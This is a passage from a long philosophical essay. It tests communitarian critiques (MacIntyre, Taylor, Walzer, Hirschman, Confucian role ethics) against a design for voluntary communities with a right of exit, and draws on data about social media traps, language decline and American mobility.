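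A chess teacher's authority is different, because the pupil can see his own game improving and may one day beat the teacher. Religious tests exclude the critics who are most likely to notice a crisis, so MacIntyre's own theory gives a tradition strong reasons to listen to dissenters and to let people come and go. Nussbaum points out that Aristotle left Thrace for Athens, that Augustine left North Africa for Rome, and that Aquinas joined the Dominicans in Paris although his family tried to kidnap him. MacIntyre admires all three, and the tradition he defends owes them a good deal, but he treats Hume as a traitor for leaving Scotland's traditions behind.

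Nussbaum thinks people from different traditions can begin from experiences that all human beings share. Everyone has to face the fear of death, for example, and people can call facing it well "courage" while they argue about what that involves. A visitor to the monks' island could ask how they live with grief or old age, and could learn something from the answer without joining. This gives the visitor more to go on than wages and weather. It may not be enough to choose by, and Nussbaum admits that moving from common problems to common norms is immensely challenging.

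Critics also accuse MacIntyre of nostalgia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that his ideal of a local community, whose members simply take up the roles society gives them, is ill-suited to large industrial societies. Nussbaum doubts that even the Greeks had such unity, since Aristotle reported that people agreed only on what to call the good life. In a later edition of *After Virtue*, MacIntyre (2007) denied that the book was at all nostalgic and said he wanted modern people to learn from some aspects of the past.

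The charge has some force against the end of the book, where he calls for local communities that can preserve moral life through a new dark age. It does not affect his account of practices, because chess, medicine and physics thrive in large modern societies. He also thought a modern state was totally unfit to impose virtue and did not want it to try. If his local communities could tolerate UniGov's teachers, they might do well under it.

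### Independence and the people who make it possible

In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), MacIntyre turned to how people become able to judge and choose. *Charles Taylor's Langue/Parole and Alasdair MacIntyre's "Networks of Giving and Receiving"* (Moore, 2013) quotes MacIntyre's complaint that moral philosophers usually mention the ill and disabled only as possible objects of benevolence, from people who always seem to be healthy and rational. Everyone begins life helpless, and most people will be ill or frail at some point. They become what MacIntyre calls independent practical reasoners only because particular other people first give them what they need, in relationships he calls networks of giving and receiving. A woman who weighs up UniGov's list sensibly is using an ability that others spent years helping her develop, mostly in a community she did not choose.

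Alexander partly recognises this with his tax on departing families. But a tax is a fixed amount owed to a particular creditor, whereas MacIntyre thinks people may have to give far more than they received, and to people who will never give them anything in return. Such a debt does not tie anyone to one island, because a woman who moves can look after a sick neighbour in the colony, much as her parents once looked after her.

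The framework helps people less if they cannot move or if no colony will admit them. Someone with severe dementia cannot use the list, and a colony that admits only healthy adults can be entirely voluntary. If MacIntyre is right about dependence, designers need to decide who will care for the people such colonies turn away. Many members of these colonies will eventually need the same care.

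## Goods that exist only when they are shared

Twenty years before MacIntyre wrote about the people who make independence possible, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued in *Atomism* (1979) that a similar dependence creates an obligation. In his view, people who claim a right to choose how they live already owe something to the kind of society in which people learn to choose.

### An obligation to belong

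Sadian (2009) writes in *Arguing from Identity* that atomists hope to explain social structures by the properties of individuals, and to understand a common good by dividing it into goods for each person. Holists think this leaves something out. In political philosophy, Taylor criticized the view that individuals have rights first and acquire obligations to a society only afterwards, usually by consent. Nozick was one of his main examples.

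The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People ascribe rights to beings with certain capacities. Nobody thinks a stone has a right to choose its religion. Human beings have that right because they can form convictions and live by them.
2. Someone who claims the right on this ground is committed to the capacity being valuable, so she cannot be indifferent to whether people develop it.
3. People develop it only in a certain kind of society. They need words for the alternatives, adults who expect them to have opinions, and laws and habits of debate that make the opinions matter.
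4. She therefore has an obligation to help sustain such a society, and this obligation is as basic as her right.

Her consent does not create the obligation, which follows from what she has to believe in order to claim the right at all.

An individualist could base a right against torture on something simpler, such as the capacity to feel pain, but it is hard to derive from that capacity a right to change her faith or leave her island. Parents also teach their children a language and a set of possible lives that the parents did not invent, so she would have trouble arguing that a loving family is all a child needs.

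The second step is the weakest. A person can value musical talent without having a duty to pay for conservatories, and similarly she might respect other people's ability to choose without having a duty to cultivate it. This reply is harder to rely on for designers who want people to be able to choose for generations to come. Alexander has already partly accepted Taylor's point, because UniGov's compulsory class exists to give children an ability that their parents may not want them to have.

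The obligation is also milder than it sounds. Like MacIntyre's debt of care, it does not tie anyone to a particular society, since Taylor's premises concern only a kind of society. But someone could not meet it by joining people who enjoy their freedom while letting the schools and courts collapse because nobody had agreed to pay for them. Nozick would expect voluntary communities to maintain these institutions, and they might, but his minimal state could not step in if they didn't.

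### A dam, a conversation and a language

A critic can accept all of this and still regard society as a tool for producing people who can choose. In *Irreducibly Social Goods* (1990), Taylor made the stronger claim that some goods have a value nobody can break down into benefits to separate individuals. He therefore opposed welfarism, the view that how good a state of affairs is depends only on how well off the individuals in it are. Much of economics relies on this view.

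A dam is an ordinary public good, not one that exists only when it is shared. It protects everyone in the valley at once, and the villagers build it together because none of them could afford to build it alone. But each villager's benefit is a dry house, and the dam would protect a single house in an empty valley just as well. Keba (2010), in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*, gives fresh air and national defence as further examples of ordinary public goods, and quotes Taylor's remark that a good of this sort is good "only because it benefits individuals".

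A conversation over dinner is harder to divide. Neither friend could have had it alone, and each enjoys it partly because they are talking with each other. Still, it is one event between two people, and each can say afterwards what it was worth to her.

The friends could not talk without a language, and their conversations did not create it. Taylor borrows a distinction from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure between *parole*, a particular act of speech, and *langue*, the system that gives the act its meaning. Speakers maintain the system by using it, but it is more than the total of what they have said, because each remark already depended on it for its meaning. Taylor thinks a culture relates to people's actions in the same way. A guest, for example, can propose a toast only where other people understand what a toast is.

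Taylor insists that this is not an ordinary relation of cause and effect. A neolithic village had too few workers to build a pyramid, but we can imagine better machines making up for the shortage, whereas we can imagine no substitute for the shared understanding that makes raising a glass a toast. He infers that a culture is not a replaceable means to the experiences people have in it. In a passage that Rothfork quotes in *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995) Notes, Questions & Answers*, Taylor says that if the experiences are worth having, the culture is worth fostering for itself.

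Some goods consist partly of a shared understanding. Two people who secretly like each other are not yet friends, because friendship requires that each know of the other's affection and count on it. Taylor takes a similar view of civic friendship and self-government. If an efficient governor took over a town and provided the same roads and courts as before, the residents would receive the same services but would no longer govern themselves together. As Keba puts Taylor's view, politics can be an enterprise that is truly "ours", and an account of what each person gets from it leaves that out.

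### A language that everyone gives up

People often defend a threatened language by pointing out that its speakers are abandoning it even though they would all prefer to keep it. This can be true even if the language is not an irreducibly social good.

A community of 1,000 people might have its own small language and be surrounded by speakers of a much larger one. Suppose each person who uses the small language every day gives every member, herself included, 0.02 units of benefit. She also loses 5 units by using it, perhaps through missed trade and time spent looking for words. If everyone uses it, each member gains 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 units and loses 5, for a net gain of 15.

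Now one woman switches to the larger language. She saves 5 units and loses only the 0.02 that her own use had given her, so she gains 4.98 and ends up with 19.98. Everyone else would also gain 4.98 by switching, however many people have already switched. If they decide separately and each looks only at her own total, they will all switch and end up with 0.

The decline is also unfair while it lasts. When 400 users remain, each nets 3 units, while those who have stopped using the language get 8 without contributing. Once fewer than 250 users remain, they are worse off than if the language had disappeared.

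A binding agreement would solve the problem. Everyone prefers 15 to 0, so each member has reason to sign a contract that takes effect only if all the others sign. Nozick's framework permits such contracts, and one of Alexander's islands could write the rule into its charter. The signers don't have to believe that the language has any value beyond what its speakers get out of it. The community's benefit of 15,000 units is the sum of what its members receive. The example therefore shows how separate choices can leave people worse off, which is a different problem from the one Taylor raised.

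Oddly, a single remaining user would still give everyone 0.02 units, although she would have nobody to talk to. An economist could easily correct this by making the benefit of each person's use depend on how many others use the language. The value would still consist of benefits to individuals, so this interdependence does not by itself refute welfarism.

### Social media as a trap

In the language example, people stop doing something they would all like to continue. The economists Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) test the opposite case in *Product market traps in social media*, which describes an experiment on whether students keep using platforms they would prefer did not exist.

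The experiment involved more than 1,000 American college students and concerned TikTok and Instagram. The researchers first asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using the platform. A computer would then draw a random offer, which a participant could receive only if her answers showed she would accept it, so she gained nothing by exaggerating. Users wanted $55 on average to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram, which by the usual economic measure means that they benefited a lot from the platforms.

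The researchers then asked about a deactivation that would include all participating students at the same university. One student, picked at random, would decide for everyone, and the researchers would pay the others whatever they needed. Now the average user was willing to pay $24 to make this happen for TikTok and $6 for Instagram. Including students who did not use the platforms raised the averages to $43 and $9.

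*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) explains the reversal with a simple model. Let *u*(1, *X*) be a person's well-being if she uses a platform when a fraction *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) her well-being if she doesn't. The usual measure of what the platform is worth to her is *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*), which compares using it with being left out. Whether she is glad the platform exists depends instead on *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, 0), which compares using it with a world where nobody does. She is in a trap when the first number is positive and the second is negative. For the speakers of the small language, the signs are the opposite.

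| | If one person stops alone | If everyone stops |
|---|---|---|
| Small language | She gains 4.98 units | Each person loses 15 units |
| TikTok, average user | She would need $55 | She would pay $24 |

Users most often said they stayed for fear of missing out, which 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users named as their main motive. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) describes "resistors", who dislike a platform but join once staying away leaves them too much worse off. Its TikTok figures of $59 and $28 come from an earlier draft of the experiment.

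The size of the effect is uncertain. The joint deactivation never took place, because the researchers did not get the required two-thirds of students at any university. Participants in the Instagram study had put the chance of success at about 45%. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users approached agreed to take part, and those who refused may well have valued the platforms more.

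The Instagram result is also fairly weak. Although the average user would have paid $6 for the joint deactivation, the median user valued the platform's existence at $10, and fewer than half wanted it gone from their campus. With TikTok, 60% of users would have paid for the joint deactivation, but only 33% said they would rather live in a world without it. A month off with one's classmates may be easier to want than a world without the app. The researchers checked whether students would say the same about any popular app, but only 5% wanted a world without digital maps. The experiment is good evidence that many of these students were in a trap, but much weaker evidence of how many people elsewhere are in one.

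The students had a full right of exit, since anyone can delete a TikTok account at no charge, but most of them would have needed payment to use it. Someone who counted accounts would conclude that they were glad to be there. Even persuading everyone to leave at once might not be enough. Bursztyn and colleagues asked users to imagine that the other participants had also received an offer to leave, and the users still wanted $39 to give up TikTok. The researchers suggest that people may enjoy being among the few who still have access. If so, students who had all left together would be tempted to go back one at a time, and, like the speakers of the small language, they would need a binding rule.

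A choice-based future can supply such rules, because a colony could ban the platform in its charter and admit only people who agreed. The researchers also discovered the trap by asking individuals whether they wanted a change that none of them could make alone.

### Whether any value is left over

Taylor's stronger claim is that some value would be left out even if someone asked every individual about every joint option and added up the answers. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas disagrees, arguing, as Keba reports, that a thing can be valuable only if it is valuable to someone, and that groups have no interests apart from those of their members. On this view, a language is good because it is good for each person who speaks it. It seems odd to insist that a culture that makes nobody's life better, now or later, is still worth something.

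Keba thinks this argument does not apply to Taylor, who never claimed that groups enjoy things over and above their members. Taylor could agree that a culture that benefits nobody is worthless, but it would not follow that a culture's value can be divided into separate benefits for each person. Singers produce a chord together, and one learns nothing about its harmony by listening to each of them in a different room. Similarly, Taylor thinks that some things are good *for us*, and that an observer who studies each person in isolation will not understand why.

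This defence answers Kukathas's objection to Taylor but weakens Taylor's claim. A welfarist can accept that people's lives go well partly because of what they share, and then judge a society by how well all those lives go, without studying anyone in isolation. To refute her, Taylor would have to show that two societies could be equally good for every member and yet differ in value because one had a richer common life. But if a common life is part of what makes people's lives go well, the members of the society with the richer common life are better off, and the welfarist has already counted that benefit. Taylor therefore defeats a crude welfarism that treats each person's benefit as something she could in principle have had alone, but not the view that whatever is good is good for someone.

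Keba raises a different objection. Taylor values culture because agency depends on it, but culture in turn depends on physical facts. Some societies regard death as a release from suffering and others regard it as a defeat, but neither view would be possible if human bodies did not die. If Taylor counts whatever makes agency possible as a good, he must also count many brute facts about the physical world. The objection shows that a thing is not valuable in its own right just because something valuable depends on it. It has less force against friendship or self-government, where the shared understanding is part of the good itself.

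Shared meanings can also make terrible things possible. Nobody can fight a duel without a common code of honour, and a caste system works only if everyone knows what each rank means. Anyone who argues that a culture is worth fostering because of the worthwhile experiences people have in it must first decide which experiences are worthwhile. Members of the culture will often disagree about this, especially those humiliated by its code.

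The argument also does not establish which culture to keep. People need a language to make choices, but a child who grows up with the more widely spoken language still has one. Liberal accounts of culture as a resource for individuals have the same problem. Taylor nevertheless defended autonomy for Quebec as a distinct cultural community, because he reasoned that when people can pursue a good only in common, it becomes a matter for public policy.

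Taylor also distinguished between ontological questions, about what people and societies are, and advocacy questions, about what policies to adopt. He held that answering the first kind does not settle the second, so an atomist can be a collectivist in politics and a holist can defend individual rights. Sadian uses this distinction against him. He largely accepts Taylor's view that serving one's community can be a good in itself, but finds that nothing in Taylor's account of persons requires a state to support declining ways of life. That seems right, because people who accept Taylor's reason to regard the end of a language as a loss still have to ask what burdens preventing it would impose and on whom.

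### What a count of choices can register

Suppose the small language is spoken on one of Alexander's islands, where officials judge how well things are going by recording what people choose. They will know how many parents pick a school that teaches in the larger language, how many speakers move away and what people will pay for lessons. They can also hold a vote on requiring every school to teach the small language. If most parents vote for the rule after enrolling their own children in schools that don't teach it, the officials will have found a trap like the one on the American campuses.

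Even so, they will not learn much from the vote about the kind of good at stake. One woman votes for the rule because she enjoys the old songs. Her neighbour is not musical and rarely leaves her house, but she thinks the islanders share something they ought to keep. An official who adds up benefits will list both women as people who would enjoy having the language around. He could learn more by letting them argue in public before the vote, because the neighbour might persuade people whose preferences he would otherwise record as fixed.

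The most serious gap appears later, if the language dies. Children who grow up using the larger language will not miss jokes they could never have understood. They are like people who have never sung with MacIntyre's monks, except that they can no longer join. When officials ask whether they are content with their island, most may say yes. Perhaps none of them will be able to imagine a world they would prefer, and the island would then pass Nozick's test.

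The islanders' contentment does not show that they have lost nothing, because they would be just as content if the loss were great. They may in fact have lost nothing, since the larger language has its own jokes and songs. A welfarist who believes that a life can go worse without the person noticing could still ask whether the islanders' lives had gone worse. If she thought people's own preferences settled what is good for them, she would have to ask while some islanders still spoke both languages.

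## What freedom to leave does to communities

Most communities lose people when members move out, marry elsewhere or stop coming, though a language can die without any of its speakers leaving home. Designers of a choice-based future have to assume that such departures leave the community much the same for those who remain. The American political theorist Michael Walzer, one of the communitarians of the 1980s, examined what these departures had done to the United States in *The Communitarian Critique of Liberalism* (1990). He shared many of the communitarians' worries, but he thought two of their arguments could not both be true.

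### Two critiques in conflict

According to the first argument, liberal theory describes liberal society correctly. People in that society are isolated individuals who share no tradition and deal with one another out of need or self-interest. Marx wrote something like this in the 1840s, and Walzer finds it again in MacIntyre. On this view, such people use their rights mainly to get away from one another, through divorce, privacy and political apathy.

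According to the second argument, liberal theory misdescribes people. Everyone is born to parents who already have relatives, neighbours, colleagues and perhaps a church, so nobody begins life among strangers. These ties survive talk of rights and contracts, but such talk leaves people without words for them and makes it harder to act on them together.

The two arguments weaken each other. If Americans have become strangers who cannot agree about the good, liberal procedures are probably the best way for them to live together. Walzer asks of such people, "how can we do anything else but put justice first?" If Americans are still closely bound to one another, the critics are wrong that society has fragmented, and they also have to explain how a false theory came to have such power over people's lives.

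Walzer thought each argument was partly right. He focused on how people are connected and set aside whether the self comes before its ends, because both sides concede points on that question so readily that there is little to win. Liberals treat a tie as voluntary when people can break it, and he wrote that "what makes a marriage voluntary is the permanent possibility of divorce". He expected ties to be less stable the easier they were to break.

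### The four mobilities

His evidence that ties were loosening was that Americans kept moving, in four senses of the word.

He began with geographic mobility. Americans apparently changed homes more often than any people in history except nomads and refugees, and he thought communities usually do best when they stay in one place. A woman who expects to move away in two years has less reason to join the school board, and her neighbours have less reason to rely on her.

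Since then Americans have become much more settled. In 1948, 20.2% of them had moved within the past year, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *United States Mover Rate at a New Record Low* (2017). Brookings' *Americans' local migration reached a historic low in 2022* reports that the rate in the same survey fell to roughly 17% in the 1980s and 8.7% in 2021–22, and Poleg's data site puts it at about 8% in 2023. *Household mobility reaches record low in 2024* (2025) reports higher rates from a different Census survey, but these also fell, from 15.4% in 2010 to 11.8% in 2024.

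Estimates differ on whether more American households moved in 2025. CRE Daily's *Household Moves Surge To Highest Level Since 2019* reports a 12.1% rise, while Real Estate News' *Only about 1 in 10 households moved in 2024, study finds* (2026) cites early estimates from Harvard researchers that show little change. Even with the rise, Americans would be moving far less than when Walzer wrote.

Walzer's second concern was social mobility. Few Americans had their parents' social position or did the same work, and he thought this made it uncertain that beliefs and customs would pass from one generation to the next. The economist Raj Chetty and his colleagues later estimated that about 90% of Americans born in 1940 earned more at thirty than their parents had, but only about half of those born in the early 1980s did. This large fall in upward mobility is less relevant to Walzer's concern, because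 people who earn less than their parents may also do different work, as when a miner's son takes a lower-paid job in a warehouse.

Walzer also believed that rates of divorce and remarriage were higher than ever, so that many children no longer heard one continuous story from the adults at home. But the divorce rate had peaked around 1980. Federal statisticians counted 4.7 divorces per 1,000 people in 1990 and about half as many in 2022. The rate fell partly because fewer people marry. When unmarried parents separate, their children also lose the continuous story, but the separation isn't counted as a divorce.

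The last mobility is political. Walzer expected voters to choose a party afresh at each election instead of inheriting one, and he thought this would weaken the local organisations that had once held neighbourhoods together. He admitted that the best predictor of a person's vote was still how their parents had voted. Party loyalty now looks stronger than he feared. When the Pew Research Center interviewed the same voters in 2018 and 2020, only about 9% had changed parties. Many Americans call themselves independents, but most lean towards one party and usually vote for it.

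### Less movement and no revival

The groups Walzer discussed mostly did not recover as Americans began to move less, though some recovery would be expected if moving was what had loosened people's ties. About a third of American workers belonged to unions in the mid-1950s, compared with about 16% in 1990 and about 10% today. Gallup found that 70% of Americans belonged to a church, synagogue or mosque in 1999, and 47% in 2020.

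These measures are rough, and people may have joined other groups that nobody counts. But the 1950s also fit poorly with Walzer's argument, because American unions and churches were strong while Americans were moving at close to the highest rate on record. Moving was probably not the main reason these groups weakened.

Walzer could answer that ties recover slowly, or that knowing one could leave loosens them even if one never does. The second answer fits his remark about marriage, but it makes the claim harder to test, because data on how many people move would no longer be evidence against it.

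He could also point out that people who stay are not always attached to where they live. In the New York Fed's *Why Do Fewer Renters Expect to Move?* (2026), renters' average estimate of their chance of moving within three years fell from about 57% in 2014 to about 37% in 2026. They still wanted to own homes about as much as before, but far more of them thought a mortgage would be very hard to get. The study does not control for differences between renters, so it does not show how much of the decline comes from housing costs. Still, a tenant who stays because she can't afford anything else may have no more to do with her neighbours than one who plans to leave soon.

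### A correction that never finishes

Walzer did not want to stop people from moving. Doing so would take massive and harsh state power, and the freedom to move is popular, although he thought it made people lonelier. He also did not think Americans had an older community to go back to. Their shared tradition is liberal, and Martin Luther King could appeal to it because his opponents knew the same language of rights. Respecting that tradition therefore means accepting that every community within it is at risk.

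What he proposed was a liberal state that deliberately favours some associations. He gave three American examples:

- The Wagner Act of 1935 required employers to bargain with a union that most workers supported, and it allowed agreements under which every worker had to join. This dealt with workers who enjoyed the union's gains without paying for them.
- Tax exemptions and matching grants help religious groups run nursing homes, hospitals and day-care centres.
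- Plant-closing laws give a town some time before its residents have to look for work elsewhere.

None of these measures stops anyone from leaving, but Walzer acknowledged that they are not neutral. The state would support the groups most likely to fit the shared values of a liberal society, so a strict sect could expect little help.

Michael Walzer expected state help for communities to work only for a while, because people in a liberal society value their freedom to break away and keep using it. He therefore thought communitarian criticism would keep returning, like pleated trousers, without ever replacing liberalism. Answering it would demand substantial work from designers. UniGov guarantees everyone's freedom to leave but does nothing in particular for the people who stay. An island could pass its own version of the Wagner Act, but a central government limited to Nozick's minimal state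 could not pass one for everyone.

### Who leaves first

Walzer's figures measure how many people move. The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) why it also matters who leaves. When an organisation gets worse, a member can leave, which he calls exit, or complain and try to improve it, which he calls voice. The members who care most about quality are often the best at complaining, but if leaving is easy they also go first, so the organisation loses them just when it needs them.

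In Hirschman's example, the most demanding parents at a declining state school move their children to private schools, and the parents who remain are less likely to fight for better teaching. On an island of 1,000 people, perhaps fifty attend the meetings, read the accounts and confront the mayor. If they all leave after one bad year, the island has lost only 5% of its population, but the mayor can do much as he likes.

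Hirschman used "loyalty" to mean an attachment that keeps people from leaving at once, so that they first try voice, or complaining. He thought exit did harm when leaving was so easy that nobody bothered to complain, but he did not think it was always harmful. A mayor listens more carefully to people who could leave, and an organisation that nobody can leave may ignore complaints altogether.

Even modest rates of departure add up. Suppose a community has no births or newcomers and a fraction *r* of its members leave each year. After *t* years the share remaining is (1 − *r*)^*t*, so half have gone when *t* = ln 2 / −ln(1 − *r*). This takes about 23 years if 3% leave each year and under seven if 10% do.

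Brookings figures imply that about 4.1% of Americans moved to a different county in 2021–22. A town that lost people at that rate and gained none would shrink by half in about 17 years. This calculation probably exaggerates the loss, because it assumes everyone is equally likely to leave. In practice, the people most inclined to move leave early, and the rate then slows.

Newcomers can replace the members who leave, but high turnover leaves a community with fewer experienced people. A community of 1,000 that loses 3% of its members a year needs 30 recruits annually, and after ten years it has about 74% of its original members. At 10% a year, it needs 100 recruits annually and has about 35% of its original members left. The higher rate would be hard on MacIntyre's monks, since a novice has to learn the singing from people who have done it for years.

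### Whether the islands would empty

One critic of Archipelago predicted that if anyone could leave and found a new island, every quarrel or threatened punishment would become a reason to go, and most communities would shrink to one or two people. The critic thought that even strict people rarely imagine their own rules being used against them.

This seems too pessimistic. Americans are free to move too, but fewer of them move each year than in the 1980s. The critic also argued that islands that have to support themselves would need to be large, and that people would put up with a community that produced the goods they wanted. If so, the islands might survive, but partly because of the goods, which would disappoint Alexander, who designed them for people who share a way of life.

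Alexander returned to the subject in 2025 in *Should Strong Gods Bet On GDP?*, a post on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten. He was responding to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who argues that a liberal society need not be a close community itself as long as people can build close communities within it. Alexander liked the theory but doubted that it was working. Even counting generously, and including the Amish, serious Christians and his own circle of rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area, he guessed that fewer than 10% of Americans belonged to such a community.

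He attributed this to money, because most people have to live near a job and so cannot live next to the people they would choose. He thinks medieval villagers were close because they were "so poor you can't leave", and that a liberal society should aim for people who are "so rich you can be wherever you want". If he is right, the abundance on MacAskill's list would help communities, even if people then raised barns together for pleasure rather than out of need.

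Several readers disagreed, and Alexander answered them in a second post on Astral Codex Ten. One said that the United States is already very rich and has some of the weakest communities anywhere, and argued that most people won't make the effort to belong when belonging is optional. Another thought people want the benefits of a close community without its burdens, and that the Amish and Hasidic Jews stay close by making it so hard to leave. A third suspected that Alexander had missed many communities because outsiders mistake them for hobbies. This reader belonged to a foam sword-fighting club whose members practised twice a week, spent most of their free time together and often married one another.

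Alexander granted that communities held together by barriers to leaving do better when people are poor. But he thought communities of like-minded people do better when people are wealthy, because members can afford to gather in one place. He also denied that effort was the main obstacle to forming them. Anyone can train to lift 300 pounds by following a routine, he argued, but someone who wants ten families to raise their children together on one street has to start something new, which may well fail.

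The New York Fed's survey gives his theory some support, since it suggests that housing costs keep people from moving, but it does not show where they would go with more money. Brookings found that people who move within a county do so mostly for housing, so many might buy a larger house nearby.

In *Cultures, communities, and atomization*, the blogger thiagovscoelho (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the medieval village. He defines a community by its members' lack of alternatives. They hide parts of themselves because they need one another to survive, and when they grow richer they no longer have to. He welcomes this change, because people can still enjoy what he calls cultures, groups with shared tastes and habits, and lose little if they don't fit in. His conclusion that wealth dissolves communities follows largely from how he defines them. But he is right that some of what people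 miss about close communities came from having nowhere else to go, and that many of those who lived in them would not want it back.

Alexander would be content with communities that last only a generation or two, provided that new ones replace them. This suits a sword-fighting club quite well but a monastery or a small language much less, because part of what the latter two offer is a connection to people who lived long before. A Mormon reader described how a community can last while its members move. Sunday services are so alike across the world that a member who moves abroad can fit into a new congregation at once, and the old one carries on as people come and go. Walzer's first mobility does little harm to a church organised like this, but a people attached to one piece of land could not copy the arrangement.

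### A right to leave and the price of leaving

The best reason to protect exit is that people can be abused when they are unable to leave. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that domestic violence fell by roughly 30% in American states that began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Much of the benefit may have gone to couples who never divorced, because a violent husband now knew his wife could leave. In Hirschman's terms, the possibility of exit strengthened her voice within the marriage.

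The freedom to leave also allows a community to be strict. A monastery can require poverty, silence and obedience because its members asked to join and may leave. A government that imposed the same rules on a whole population would be tyrannical. Walzer's critics can fairly say that the freedom to leave, though it puts communities at risk, also makes it safe to let them demand so much of their members.

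Both arguments support a right to leave: nobody may keep a member by force or force her to return. Neither requires that she lose nothing by leaving. Walzer confuses the right to leave with leaving without loss when he says that a tie is voluntary only if alternatives are easily available. A woman who leaves a choir after thirty years loses the singing and perhaps most of her friends. That may be a heavy loss, but nobody imposed it to keep her there, and she sang of her own free will all along.

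Other burdens on people who leave are more suspect. Some communities forbid members to speak to anyone who leaves, even a son or daughter. Hutterite colonies, which hold property in common, have generally let departing members take no share of it, so someone may leave at fifty with no savings. Some ultra-Orthodox Jews are more fluent in Yiddish than in English, as Alexander notes, and would struggle to find work outside. UniGov's free ticket covers only the journey, and its class for children helps somewhat with the last problem but not with shunning or the lack of savings.

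A designer could ease these burdens without making it effortless to leave. A colony might pay a departing member a share of what she helped build, spread over several years so that one family's decision didn't bankrupt everyone else. It might also ask for a few months' notice, except from anyone in danger. That would give the mayor time to hear why she was leaving and her neighbours time to decide whether they had the same complaint.

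## Persons defined by their relationships: Confucian and African accounts

A colony that asks a departing member for notice and pays out her share treats her and her neighbours as separate parties to an agreement. The American philosophers Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames would object that she is not separate in this way, because a person has no self apart from her relationships. They call this view role ethics and drew it from early Confucian texts, above all the *Analects*, a record of the sayings of Confucius (551–479 BCE) and his students. Since the 1980s, African philosophers have debated a related idea, that people become persons through their community. If either idea is right, designers who want to protect someone's freedom to leave have to ask what about her they are protecting.

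### The sum of a person's roles

Ames, in *Confucian Role Ethics* (2011), argued that scholars had forced Confucian thought into Western categories, especially virtue ethics, which centres on character. Rosemont developed the case against individualism in *Against Individualism* (2015). Rosemont and Ames's 2016 collection, also titled *Confucian Role Ethics*, includes an essay in which Rosemont imagines asking the ghost of Confucius, "Who am I?" The ghost would answer that Rosemont is first of all the son of Henry Sr. and Sally Rosemont, and also a husband, father, neighbour and teacher. Rosemont concludes, "I am the totality of roles I live".

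Rosemont avoids saying that he plays these roles, because an actor who plays Hamlet is somebody else when he goes home. The roles also affect one another. If Rosemont's wife died, a bachelor friend might invite him on a three-month cruise, which the friend would never have suggested to a married man. Rosemont thinks such changes literally make him a different person. This goes further than Sandel's claim that some attachments are part of who a person is. Rosemont and Ames count Sandel, MacIntyre and Taylor among the individualists.

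Two Confucian terms describe how people live their roles well. *Ren*, which Rosemont and Ames translate as "consummate conduct", is humane conduct. *Li* is ritual propriety, which covers everyday manners and customs as well as ceremonies. In the *Analects*, Confucius's student Master Zeng says on his deathbed that the most important parts of *li* are a dignified bearing, which keeps violence at a distance; a proper facial expression, which invites trust; and careful speech, which keeps out vulgarity. He says that arranging the ritual vessels can be left to minor officials.

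Youzi, a student of Confucius, calls reverence for parents and respect for elder brothers the root of *ren*. At home, a child first learns to consider particular people, whose habits and needs she knows well, and later extends this consideration to strangers. *Virtues and Roles in Early Confucian Ethics* explains that, on this reading, what counts as *ren* can differ a good deal between roles, so a kind father and a kind judge may have to act quite differently.

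Many liberals think people deserve respect because they can direct their own lives, whatever family or country they were born into. Rosemont and Ames think that without a person's family, language and friends, no chooser remains to hold rights. As part of their evidence, Rosemont points out that classical Chinese had no words for "freedom", "autonomy", "rights" or "choice", or even for "ought".

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can have an idea without a single word for it, and the *Analects* does contain an ordinary verb for choosing, *ze*. Confucius uses it when he asks how anyone who chooses not to live among humane people could be wise. A child reading UniGov's list of communities faces a question close to this one. Rosemont could reply that a person can choose a neighbourhood without having a self prior to all her roles. That is true, but Kymlicka's chooser, who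 questions some commitments while relying on others, does not need such a self either.

### The father who stole a sheep

In the best-known passage on family loyalty in the *Analects*, a governor boasts of a man in his district who was so upright that he reported his own father for taking a sheep. Confucius answers that where he comes from, upright fathers and sons cover for each other, and that their uprightness lies in doing so.

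Chinese scholars have argued fiercely about this answer. Liu Qingping holds that putting family first in this way leads to corruption, since an official who would hide his father's theft might also hide his cousin's fraud. Guo Qiyong replies that people learn to care about others by first caring about their families. Rosemont and Ames side with Guo, but they think both men start from the wrong question. They ask how a son can keep his relationship with his father intact while limiting the damage to everyone else, rather than whether it is just for him to protect a criminal.

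Rosemont and Ames compare the case to that of a parent whose child has been shoplifting. The parent could call the police and the newspapers, but most parents would take the child back to the shop and have her return what she took and talk to the shopkeeper. The child would also learn something this way. They assume that the son in the *Analects* would likewise try to repay the owner of the sheep.

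But Confucius doesn't mention repayment or the sheep's owner, and a grown man who steals livestock is not much like a child who steals a lipstick. Rosemont and Ames respond to this difference by saying that a better community would have produced a better adult. That may be right, but it doesn't help someone whose sheep has already been stolen.

The passage supports a more limited rule, that the state should not force people to help it prosecute their relatives. Since 2013, Chinese courts have been unable to compel a defendant's spouse, parents or children to appear as witnesses. Under such a rule, the police could still investigate the theft of the sheep, but the son could not be forced to testify.

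### What takes the place of choice

A person who is the sum of her roles still has to decide how to live, but she is mostly deciding how to be a good daughter or teacher. Rosemont and Ames think roles come with standards, much as MacIntyre thinks practices do, so that anyone who knows what teaching is can tell a good teacher from a bad one.

Doing a role well can include opposing people in authority. In the *Classic of Family Reverence*, translated by Rosemont and Ames, Master Zeng asks whether a son is filial if he simply obeys his father. Confucius is appalled and says that a son must remonstrate with a father who is about to do wrong. A favourable review of Rosemont's *Against Individualism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts this duty with a survey of Western philosophers on the family, in which none even hinted that children might have a right or a duty to correct their parents.

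But the early texts set limits on protest. According to *The Analects of Confucius*, a true son keeps to his father's ways for three years after his father dies. The *Book of Rites*, another Confucian classic, says that a minister who has protested three times without success should leave the ruler's service, but a son who has protested three times to his parents without success should follow them, weeping.

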